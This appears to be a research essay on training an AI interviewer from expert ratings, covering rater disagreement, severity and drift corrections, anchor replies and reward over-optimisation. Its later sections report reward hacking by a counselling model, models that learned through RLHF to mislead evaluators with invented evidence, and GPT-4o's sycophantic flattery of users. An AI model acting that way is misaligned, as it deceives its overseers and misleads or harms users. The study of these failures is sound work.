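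This is strong evidence against the idea that experts can't agree about suicide risk. But all six clinicians worked for the same company, and the rubric already included answers to some of the questions the psychiatrists had disagreed on. Under VERA-MH, for instance, a chatbot that doesn't tell a user it is an AI can't get the top rating for boundaries. Clinicians who think the reminder is unnecessary can still apply that rule consistently. Their agreement then shows that they interpret the rubric the same way, but the people who wrote the rubric chose the standard.

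Some serious disagreement also remained. In 27.5 percent of the 229 differences, one clinician chose the best rating and the other chose "High Potential for Harm".

Adjudication, in which experts discuss a contested reply until they settle on one score, fixes slips and misreadings. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it can do more. They argue that their psychiatrists had already calibrated, that one of them would have to give up a clinical philosophy for the panel to agree, and that discussion can't uncover a right answer where none exists. Long discussion might also produce conformity. The first argument is weak, because 90 minutes with an ambiguous rubric isn't much calibration, and the VERA-MH team achieved far more with a better form. The second and third hold wherever experts disagree about what a reply should do. In those cases, adjudication means choosing a policy, and a developer should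 record whose view prevailed.

### Correcting for severity

Building each preference pair from a single rater's scores removes the effect of some raters being consistently harsher than others. But raters with different standards can still prefer opposite replies, and the data will then contain contradictory pairs.

Some raters' standards would be mostly lost if their ratings were converted into preference pairs. Rater C gave 92 percent of replies a 2 for boundaries, so two replies picked at random would both have a 2 about 85 percent of the time. A developer who drops ties would get few pairs from Rater C, the psychiatrist with the firmest view on boundaries, and Rater A's preferences would dominate the reward.

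A many-facet Rasch model corrects the scores themselves. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for people and language models that rate summaries, and the same equation works for interview replies:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the reply, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ the difficulty of moving from score c to the next. Suppose that θ − δ − τ is 0.5 for the step from 3 to 4. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 then picks 4 over 3 with probability 0.73, and a strict rater with a severity of 1.0 does so with probability 0.38. The model estimates all the quantities together, so a reply's estimated quality isn't lower just because a strict rater scored it.

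A single severity value would not describe Rater C, who scored 0.55 points below Rater A overall but about 0.43 points above on the two harm factors. Adding 0.55 to all of Rater C's scores would narrow the gap on empathy but widen the one on harm to about a point. A separate severity for each factor would avoid this. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) shows why developers should check for such patterns. It fitted a series of these models to hate-speech ratings by nine language models and found that the language models differed from human raters in severity, in how they used the scale, and in how they reacted to the group under attack.

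A correction can also be applied to the reward model's output. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a straight line for each rater that converts this output into that rater's scores. The line's offset captures the rater's severity, and its slope captures how widely the rater spreads scores. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each line toward the average of all raters, more strongly for raters with fewer ratings.

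Raj tested this correction on 1,394 people who had rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a person's score fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, a drop of 8.6 percent. The share of pairs in which the model picked the reply that the person preferred stayed at 68.3 percent. Raj proves that this share can't change as long as the slope is positive, because a higher reward then always converts into a higher score, which preserves the predicted order of any two replies for a given rater. The correction therefore adjusts for differences in how severely raters score and how widely they spread their scores, but not for differences in their standards.

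Severity correction could do harm with the boundaries scores. Nearly all the replies lacked the reminder that Rater C wanted, so Rater C's different standard produced the same pattern of low scores that a severe rater would. The correction would raise those scores to the other raters' level and remove the demand for a reminder from the reward. Only replies that contained the reminder could have shown that Rater C wanted something specific. A developer who suspects such a case should add replies that differ on the disputed point, or ask the expert.

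### Reward models that keep the disagreement

The alternative is to train a reward model that represents the differences between experts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that developers differ widely on whether to preserve disagreement or average it away, and often give no reason for their choice.

The Bradley–Terry model averages away disagreement between experts, and the resulting rewards don't show it. If seven in ten experts prefer reply B, the model gives B the same advantage whether the experts truly disagree or all ten consider B slightly better but often misjudge such close calls. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this as absorbing the disagreement into a smaller gap between the rewards.

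The paper's remedy builds on an older idea, which is to give each reply a mean reward μ and a variance σ². If the two rewards vary independently, the probability that a rater prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preferences alone can't determine all these numbers. A 70 percent preference for B fits a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1, and it fits a gap of 1.05 with a spread of 2 equally well. The method therefore asks for two extra yes-or-no labels on each reply, which say whether it clears a lower and a higher threshold. For an interviewer, these might be "acceptable" and "excellent". If experts split over whether a reply is even acceptable, the model learns a wide spread for it.

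A mean and a variance cannot show whether raters have split into two groups, as they often do. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines replies that several people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The ratings formed separate clusters for 28 percent of the replies, and 24 percent received both low and high ratings. The paper's reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each reply, and it matched the spread of human ratings better than models that predict a single score or apply one distribution to all replies. This is the most direct test of the approach so far, but the raters judged the general helpfulness of chatbot replies, not interviewing by expert standards.

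A predicted spread shows that experts differ, but not which experts prefer which replies. To show that, the model has to predict scores separately for each rater or school of thought. Adding a single number per rater isn't enough because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, that number stays the same in every context. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their clinical outlook before rating, so that each score can be labelled with that outlook. This is difficult with a small panel, since one expert may be the only source of data on an outlook.

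GRPO still needs one reward for each reply, even if a model predicts the experts' disagreement well. Suppose two experts give one reply 5 and 2, and another reply 3 and 3. The first reply has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. If the developer follows only one expert, the reply that expert prefers gets the higher reward. Jafari and colleagues would also send cases with strong disagreement to a person. That makes sense once a system is in use, but leaving contested replies out of training would remove a disproportionate number about suicide and psychosis.

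AI interviewers have an advantage over general chatbots here, because a study or clinic usually picks its interviewing method before it picks its raters. A project that uses Descriptive Experience Sampling has no reason to include a motivational interviewing coach's score for reply A in its reward. Raters from one tradition will still disagree on some things. GPTCoach, for example, reports an ICC of only 0.45 among its coders on emphasising autonomy. But more of the remaining disagreement is likely to be the kind that calibration and averaging can reduce.

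## Does the experts' standard stay fixed as the loop runs?

Experts who agree closely with one another today may score differently in three months. This matters because they rate the interviewer's replies again after each round of training. If the average rating falls from 3.4 out of 5 in the first round to 3.3 after training, the interviewer may have become slightly worse. But the experts may instead have grown stricter, started to care about a fault they hadn't noticed before, or just scored a little differently that day.

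If nobody rates the new replies, the experts' old scores stay the same while the interviewer's replies become less like the ones the experts rated. The reward model trained on those scores then goes out of date.

### The same reply on another day

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in their own fields twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, each researcher saw six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the participants weren't told this. The intraclass correlation between their two ratings of that idea's overall quality was 0.59, so about 41 percent of the variation came from people departing from their own earlier scores. On the scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating would have to change by 4.4 points before we could be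 confident that the change was more than noise.

This kind of inconsistency doesn't push ratings in any one direction, so averaging many ratings mostly cancels it out. It does more damage when a preference pair depends on one expert's scores from one afternoon.

Many studies can't measure whether the experts' standard stays fixed. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025) had three physicians rate 60 conversations between a clinician and an AI patient. Differences between the physicians explained 18 percent of the variance in ratings on one item and at most 5 percent on the others. Differences between repeated conversations with the same case and type of clinician explained 60 percent or more.

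Each repetition was a new conversation, so if a physician gave one a 5 and the next a 3, the AI patient may have performed worse or the physician may have scored less generously. These figures therefore can't establish that the AI patient varied more than the physicians' scoring, though they seem to show this and the paper's abstract largely attributes the inconsistency to the AI. Comparing the three physicians' scores helps a little, because a real difference between conversations should affect all three. It still can't distinguish one physician's lapse from a considered objection that the other two don't share. That would require the same physician to rate the same transcript twice. The physicians had rated some conversations when they created them, but the team then changed the scoring criteria, so those ratings can't be compared with the later ones.

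A model judge's standard can also shift. When Cook and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate all the conversations three times, its scores seemed to be similar within each run but to differ in overall level from one run to the next. A developer who scored the old interviewer in one run and the new one in another could mistake that shift for progress.

### Severity that shifts over time

Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater scores work of the same quality. Unlike random inconsistency, it has a direction, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

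The clearest evidence comes from a practical exam for medical students. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, analysed scores that examiners gave to videos shown between live students. Some examiners saw a given video early in the session and others saw it late. Scores averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late, on a scale from 6 to 27. Because the early and late videos were the same, differences between students can't explain the gap. It was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but nearly a quarter of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for a shift of that size to change the result.

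Scores across the whole exam showed no significant trend, and the researchers call their finding tentative. They also review one exam in which scores rose by 0.88 percent per station and another in which scores fell by 0.14 percent. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction that assumes experts always become stricter.

These shifts took place within a single exam. In the study by Zhang, Wang and Chen, the average rating of an unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points over several weeks, but the 95 percent confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that individuals are inconsistent than that the whole group's standard moved.

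Training may keep standards steadier for much longer. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports that practitioners' ratings were still close to reference ratings after one year (315 practitioners) and after three years (193 practitioners). The average correlation was at least 0.885 on every subscale. However, correlation doesn't detect a uniform change in severity. If a rater began scoring everything one point lower, their correlation with the reference wouldn't change.

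Teams that code recorded counselling sessions treat drift as a routine risk. *Correspondence between practitioners’ self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* reports that coders at a Swedish laboratory complete 120 hours of training, code sessions together every week, and double-code 12 randomly selected recordings twice a year. *Motivational interviewing may facilitate professional interactions with inspectees during environmental inspections* reports that the laboratory's weekly training lasts three hours, which adds up to 156 hours per coder over 52 weeks. Even so, agreement on two of the measures was only fair at the midpoint of the first study.

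Double-coding reveals when one coder drifts from the others, but not when the whole team drifts together, which weekly discussion might even encourage. The team in *Motivational interviewing competencies among UK family nurse partnership nurses* therefore also compared its coding with an outside coder's at the end. In *Treatment Fidelity of a Nurse-Led Motivational Interviewing-Based Pre-Treatment in Pain Rehabilitation*, two raters compared their scores with a coding laboratory's reference ratings before they began.

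*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* extends the model described earlier to track changes in each rater's severity over time. But if every expert becomes stricter at once and every reply is new, the scores look the same as they would if the interviewer had become worse. Experts have to rate some of the same replies before and after the change for any model to distinguish the two cases.

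### Criteria that change during grading

Experts may also change what they are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build software with language models as they graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. A tool turned the participants' criteria into automatic checks. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of the five first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were.

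Another participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. An expert who does this looks reliable, but the scores no longer reflect what the expert thinks.

The researchers call this *criteria drift* and doubt that more grading time would end it, because the criteria depend on the outputs people see. Their evidence comes only from sessions of up to 40 minutes with software practitioners, but the same drift could easily happen when experts rate an interviewer's replies. Reply B, the question about the moment of the beep, might deserve a 4 while the untrained interviewer rarely asks it. Once training makes the question common, it might sound mechanical. The earlier 4 wouldn't have been a mistake, since the problem hadn't yet appeared.

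Later studies have had mixed results. Zhang, Wang and Chen found no significant change in how much weight participating researchers gave to eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, when judging an idea overall. But the form fixed the eight qualities in advance, so the analysis couldn't detect whether participants considered any others. Participants also rated some qualities much less consistently than others. Agreement between their first and second ratings was 0.60 for originality and 0.28 for clarity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

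*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated language models' answers over three rounds merged the listed criteria into a few broad impressions. They also tended to favour long answers with many references, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. So a developer shouldn't treat every change in the experts' judgement as an improvement. The standard improves if experts start to notice mechanical questions, but probably not if they start to prefer longer ones.

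### Scoring the interviewer against its own past

Experts might score the same reply lower as the interviewer improves, even if their idea of a good reply hasn't changed. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Each participant first saw two runs by a dog that was bad, alright or good at this. On the third run, every dog showed the "alright" behaviour, avoiding the forbidden squares but taking a detour. Participants scored this run lower when the dog had done better before.

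Participants gave feedback on each of the dog's steps, on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third run, the average was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, participants praised the same step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is best understood as an *advantage*, the quantity that GRPO calculates by subtracting a group's average reward. In their version:

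advantage = value of this reply − average value of the replies the learner usually gives

The expert has already done the subtraction. Suppose the values are 2 for reply A, 3 for "Can you say more about that moment?", and 4 for reply B. An expert who scores this way would give the following feedback.

| Reply | Value | Feedback when the interviewer usually gives A | Feedback when it usually gives B |
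|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| "Can you say more about that moment?" | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| B | 4 | +2 | 0 |

The expert ranks the replies in the same order both times, but an algorithm that treats the scores as absolute and combines them can get the order wrong. Suppose B has one early score of +2 and three later scores of 0, averaging 0.5, while the middle reply has only its early score of +1. A reward model fitted to these scores would rate the middle reply higher, and training would make B less likely because the interviewer had already learned it well.

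MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure in a robot trained with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as samples of a fixed reward. They rewarded the robot heavily for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one small reward for this, which lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove forward. Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback directly as an advantage, so any positive reward strengthens the behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks.

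A developer can avoid most of the problem without COACH by comparing only scores from the same round. GRPO advantages and preference pairs depend only on differences between scores, so the baseline the expert subtracts cancels out. But plotting the average score over several rounds would be misleading, because the average could stay near zero even if the interviewer improved a lot.

It is uncertain how far this applies to experts rating an AI interviewer. The dog experiment doesn't fit the advantage account perfectly, because that account predicts a score of about zero for a dog that behaved as before, not the −18.3 it received. The participants were also deciding how to teach an animal, whereas experts with a rubric are judging a transcript and may not know which version of the interviewer produced it. In a related test, Yeates and colleagues found no sign that examiners scored a video lower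 after seeing strong students, although three earlier experiments had found such an effect. Describing each score level clearly and not telling experts which version they are rating should reduce the risk that their standard shifts.

### The interviewer leaves the recordings behind

A reward model can go out of date even if the experts' standard stays the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's replies gives a statistically inconsistent estimate for the changed policy, so even unlimited ratings of the old replies wouldn't necessarily produce the best reward model for the new ones.

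The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically and weight each old reply by its new probability divided by its old one. If training raises the probability of reply B from 0.01 to 0.20, its rating counts 20 times as much. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, the developer has to know the original probabilities, which don't exist for recordings of human interviewers. Large weights also make the reward model depend heavily on a few ratings, and weighting can't supply ratings for kinds of reply that were never recorded.

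*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated training of commercial chatbots, shows how badly reward models can do on later data. Its reward models predicted people's preferences in later batches with about 55 to 60 percent accuracy for fixed conversations and 50 to 55 percent for interactive ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy on a new batch improved once the developers added it to the training data. The new replies didn't necessarily cause the low accuracy, because the raters' preferences may also have changed between batches.

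A reward model can stay accurate while it is being used for training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a reward on answers from four language models, then froze it and used it to train a fifth. Over 25,600 answers in each run, its estimates stayed close to the true share of correct answers and never overstated it on average. This check was possible because the tasks had answer keys. Interviews have none, so only new expert ratings can show whether the reward is still accurate.

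A judge's high accuracy on old data doesn't show that it will train a good policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the type of judge that did better on a fixed test produced the weaker policy in seven of eight comparisons. The reason is unclear because policy quality was also measured by a learned model. The result doesn't establish whether a policy also exploits an outdated reward model.

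### Correcting with anchor replies

Anchor replies are recorded replies that experts rate again in each round. Because the replies stay the same, a change in their average score has to come from the raters. Here are the averages from the opening example, with a set of anchors added.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor replies | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 |
| Interviewer's new replies in each round | 3.4 | 3.3 | −0.1 |

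The corrected improvement is the change in the new replies minus the change in the anchors:

−0.1 − (−0.3) = +0.2

By the first round's standard, the second round's replies would have averaged about 3.6. The interviewer improved while its scores fell.

This calculation assumes that the experts became equally strict about every reply, so the developer should also check the anchors individually. If nearly all of them fell by about 0.3, a good explanation is that the experts became stricter overall. But the average would also fall by 0.3 if one anchor in ten, each containing a repeated question, fell by 3 points and the rest stayed the same. In that case, the experts would have adopted a new standard that penalizes repeated questions. If the anchors are typical of the first round and the trained interviewer no longer repeats questions, it has improved by 0.2 under the new standard but become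 0.1 worse under the old one. The developer then has to decide which standard to apply.

Detecting an improvement of 0.2 points also takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 100 anchors and 100 new replies in each round, and both individual scores and the changes in anchor scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95 percent margin of error is then about 0.34, so the true change could be zero. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 300 anchors and 300 new replies per round.

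The study of research ideas shows how uncertain a correction can be in practice. Between the two rounds of rating, Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted their idea-selection system to match the participants' first ratings. The newly selected AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but scores for the unchanged ideas rose by 0.44. This left a corrected change of −0.16, and they conclude that the apparent gain disappeared. But the confidence interval ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so a moderate real improvement is still possible. The unchanged ideas also came from published papers and scored much higher than the AI ideas, so raters' standards may not have shifted equally for both.

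There therefore need to be enough anchors, and they need to resemble the replies whose ratings they correct. Zhang, Wang and Chen used only one anchor per person because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes. Experts may also start to recognise the anchors, and replacing some of them each round would reduce this risk.

### Other checks and fresh ratings

Hidden repeats measure each expert's own inconsistency. The developer slips a few replies that an expert has already rated into a later batch. If one reply in ten is a repeat, the panel spends a tenth of its time on replies it has already judged. An expert who remembers a reply can look more consistent than usual. When the two scores differ, the repeat doesn't show which is better.

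A developer can avoid the question of severity by giving the old and new interviewers the same remark and asking an expert which reply is better, without saying which interviewer wrote which. The physicians who compared the trained and original ResidencyRL models made this kind of judgement about whole consultations. The expert has to read two replies for each judgement, and the result doesn't show whether the expert would have made the same choice three months earlier. If the remarks all come from old recordings, the comparison also misses situations that only the new interviewer creates.

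Dated versions of the rubric can record changes that experts make deliberately, but not changes in judgement that nobody wrote down. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends storing each version together with the reward model that uses it. Keeping this record takes little effort, but after a revision, someone has to rate the old replies again on the changed criteria or leave them out of training.

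A reward model can learn how experts judge the interviewer's current replies only from fresh ratings of those replies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that more frequent updates improve results more, but that training new models each time requires heavy computation. Its method reduces that computation by updating the existing models as new choices arrive. For an interviewer, expert time may be the tighter limit. At three minutes a reply, one expert needs 15 hours in every round to rate 300 fresh replies, and another 15 to rate 300 anchors.

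Letting the reward model label the new replies itself would save that time, but *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found only limited gains from doing so. Fresh expert ratings, however, include any change in the experts' severity since the last round. If a developer adds them to older scores without anchors, the reward model may learn that the newest replies are worse when the experts have only become stricter.

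## Does pleasing the raters improve the interview?

Training can raise the reward while the interviews get worse, even if the experts agree well with one another and their anchor ratings show that their standard hasn't changed. The policy can exploit errors in the reward model by writing replies that score well but that the experts would rate poorly. It can also learn what wins over the experts, so that they approve of replies that don't improve the interview.

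A developer needs to know which of these is happening, because new expert ratings reveal only the errors in the reward model. If the reward model has come to favour replies that begin with "Okay", an expert who reads fifty of them in a row will notice. But if the interviewer answers the remark about the brother with "So you were picturing his face", an expert may take this for attentive listening and score it 4, although the participant never mentioned a face. More ratings of the same kind would only confirm the score.

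### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation means training against an imperfect reward for so long that true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters, and its score counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. Smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them, and a policy then trained against the smaller models. Their reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

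gold score = d × (α − β × log d), where d = √KL

KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink (this β is not the penalty weight from earlier). With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It falls back to zero when d is 7.4, and further training leaves the policy worse than the starting model.

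Random error in the reward explains part of the shortfall. If the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, choosing replies with a high reward favors those whose noise happened to raise it. When quality and noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in reward is a gain in true quality. Such noise would slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it. Since true quality fell, the policy must have found worse errors, such as kinds of reply that the reward model badly misjudged.

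Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. At three minutes each, 2,000 comparisons would take an expert 100 hours. Real experts might have to supply more, since the gold model's ratings never contradicted each other.

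*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use the formula to work out how many expert ratings would make a given amount of training safe. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment was also right by definition, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a policy fools the raters themselves.

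### A counselling model that learned to say "Okay"

Baldo and colleagues, from the health company Sword Health and research institutes in Lisbon, produced the same curve with a reward model built on clinical psychologists' annotations. The reward model ordered 78.5 percent of its test pairs correctly. Against it, they trained the policy, a 35-billion-parameter model already tuned for clinical use, for 200 steps on a private set of 10,000 conversation samples.

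As an outside measure, the researchers used *MindEval*, a benchmark that Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed with clinical psychologists. The model being tested counsels 50 simulated patients, and a model judge scores each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The second row of the table shows the remedy, which the researchers call Dynalize.

| Training reward | Best MindEval score | MindEval score at step 200 | Reward-model score near the end |
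|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Reward model with penalties (Dynalize) | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

With the reward model alone, the reward rose throughout, while the MindEval score rose and then fell. Of the two finished models, the one with the higher reward was the worse counsellor.

The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 percent. By the end, over 90 percent of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits the researchers had identified, such as asking several questions at once, and the average reply showed more than four. About half the fall in the MindEval score came from a single criterion, which covers natural, non-formulaic wording. Scores for clinical accuracy, professional conduct, assessment and the therapeutic relationship also fell, by 0.12 to 0.25 points.

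In one of the published samples, a client describes meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream. The model trained on reward alone praises how the client "framed" this, asks what she was like "on that first date", and adds a second question offering other topics. The reply sounds warm and interested, but the model has misread the answer, which didn't mention a first date.

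Habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In a parallel experiment on story writing, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also writes private reasoning before each story, and the share of this reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties for particular habits. Every five training steps, a language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies with their reward-model scores. It looks for faults in the replies that scored above their group's average, which training is about to make more common. If it finds the same fault in at least two groups, it writes a short description that a judge can check against a single reply, and a further check discards duplicates. A smaller model judge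 then compares every new reply with the current list:

reward = r − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

A reply that the reward model scores at 1.2 drops to 0.2 if it triggers two penalties, which puts it below a reply scored at 0.6 that triggers none. The system removes a penalty once the sampled replies stop triggering it.

Several of the 20 penalties match familiar interviewing rules. The earliest, from step 5, is for telling clients what they have realised before they have said it. Penalties for asking several questions at once and for filler such as "Okay, so" followed at steps 37 and 47. Other runs added penalties for unearned praise and for offering an interpretation before asking a question. At the end of training, replies showed fewer than two of the 20 habits on average. That figure is biased in Dynalize's favour, because the model was trained against the same descriptions and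 the same judge.

But the penalties come from a language model, and an expert might reject some of them. One from a later run applies to restating the client's words before asking a question, yet motivational interviewing depends on such reflections. Another applies to questions wrapped in qualifying phrases, and a judge could well apply it to the "if anything" in reply B. Baldo and colleagues report no expert review of the list, although an expert could read 20 short descriptions in a few minutes.

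### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues tested two other fixes for the reward-only run. In one, the policy gave up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and its reward was their average score. The reward model's input then included the earlier replies, so it might give a lower score to a fourth "Okay" in a row. The MindEval score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and stacked questions appeared again.

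The other approach was to train the reward model on its mistakes. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during training, each ranking a high-scoring reply with no penalties above a reply with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and trained a new reward model, but the policy exploited that one as well. The problem didn't show up in accuracy on the test pairs, which barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 percent.

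They describe the habits found in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, which would mean that the policy develops new errors as fast as anyone corrects the old ones. Their list only partly supports this, since at least six of its 15 penalties closely resemble earlier ones, including those for stacked questions, menus of options and long restatements. The retraining may have failed to remove some of the faults it targeted. The psychologists also took no part in choosing the new pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what fresh expert comparisons would have achieved.

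### How far to trust the counselling result

Nobody outside the company can repeat the counselling experiment, because the conversations and the reward model are private. There is a good reason not to publish the conversations, since they came from real people. The story-writing experiment used public data and a public reward model and showed the same pattern, so the pattern is probably not due to a quirk of the private data.

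MindEval is also a Sword Health product, and the two papers share three authors. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so Dynalize may have trained the policy to give replies that GLM in particular scores highly. Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same conversations, and the decline appeared in both sets of scores too. Near the end of training, Dynalize led by 0.45 points with GLM as judge and by 0.46 and 0.64 with the others. The choice of judge therefore doesn't explain the result, though language models may all mark down formulaic replies more than clients would.

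Pombal and colleagues checked their judge against four psychologists. Rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 between the judge and each psychologist, and from 0.12 to 0.39 between pairs of psychologists. The judge agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases. Its scores are too unreliable to determine which of two conversations is better, though averages over 50 patients are steadier. The check also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge rather than GLM 5.2.

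The decline on MindEval is therefore fairly well established. Its cause is less certain, because no psychologist rated the trained model's replies. Psychologists might have rejected them, which would mean the reward model was at fault. Or they might have liked many of them when judging each one separately, since a single "Okay" does no harm.

### Convincing but wrong answers

Researchers need tasks with known answers to show that training can fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used programming problems and questions about long texts. Paid evaluators judged answers written before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

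| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators made an effort to check the work, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained model invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote to catch mistakes.

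When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had limited time. An expert who reads an interview transcript without time pressure should be harder to fool. But an interview has no answer key, so nobody could calculate how often the expert was wrong. The nearest equivalent to a fabricated quotation is a fluent restatement of something the participant never said, like the picture of the brother's face. The expert has to compare every reply with the participant's words to catch it.

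### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT went wrong in a simpler way, by telling people what they liked to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

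Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, nobody can say how much of the problem the votes caused.

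Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were experienced model designers, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

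By talking freely with the model, the testers noticed a problem that didn't show in the numbers, though they could describe it only vaguely. A form that asked them to score single replies from 1 to 5 would probably not have captured their warning. If an interviewing expert gives every reply a 4 and then remarks that the interviewer has become odd, a developer should take the remark seriously even though the average rating hasn't changed.

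### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out that light training of this kind makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs if replies that agree with those beliefs earn a higher average reward than replies that correct them.

The same applies to praise, and the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how far it could spread. Suppose half of an interviewer's replies contain praise, and each of these earns 0.2 more reward than the rest. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of praise rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, so 88 percent of replies contain it after training. If only one reply in a hundred contained praise at the start, the same reward difference would raise the share to about 7 percent. A small bias among the raters therefore does the most damage when the starting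 model already often produces what they favor.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) had people mark excessive praise in the replies of two current models and found it in 17.0 percent of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. GPT-5.4's rate was near zero on economics and chemistry questions but 49.6 percent on moral ones. Interviews about people's opinions and experiences are more like the moral questions, because they have no right answers for the model to stick to.

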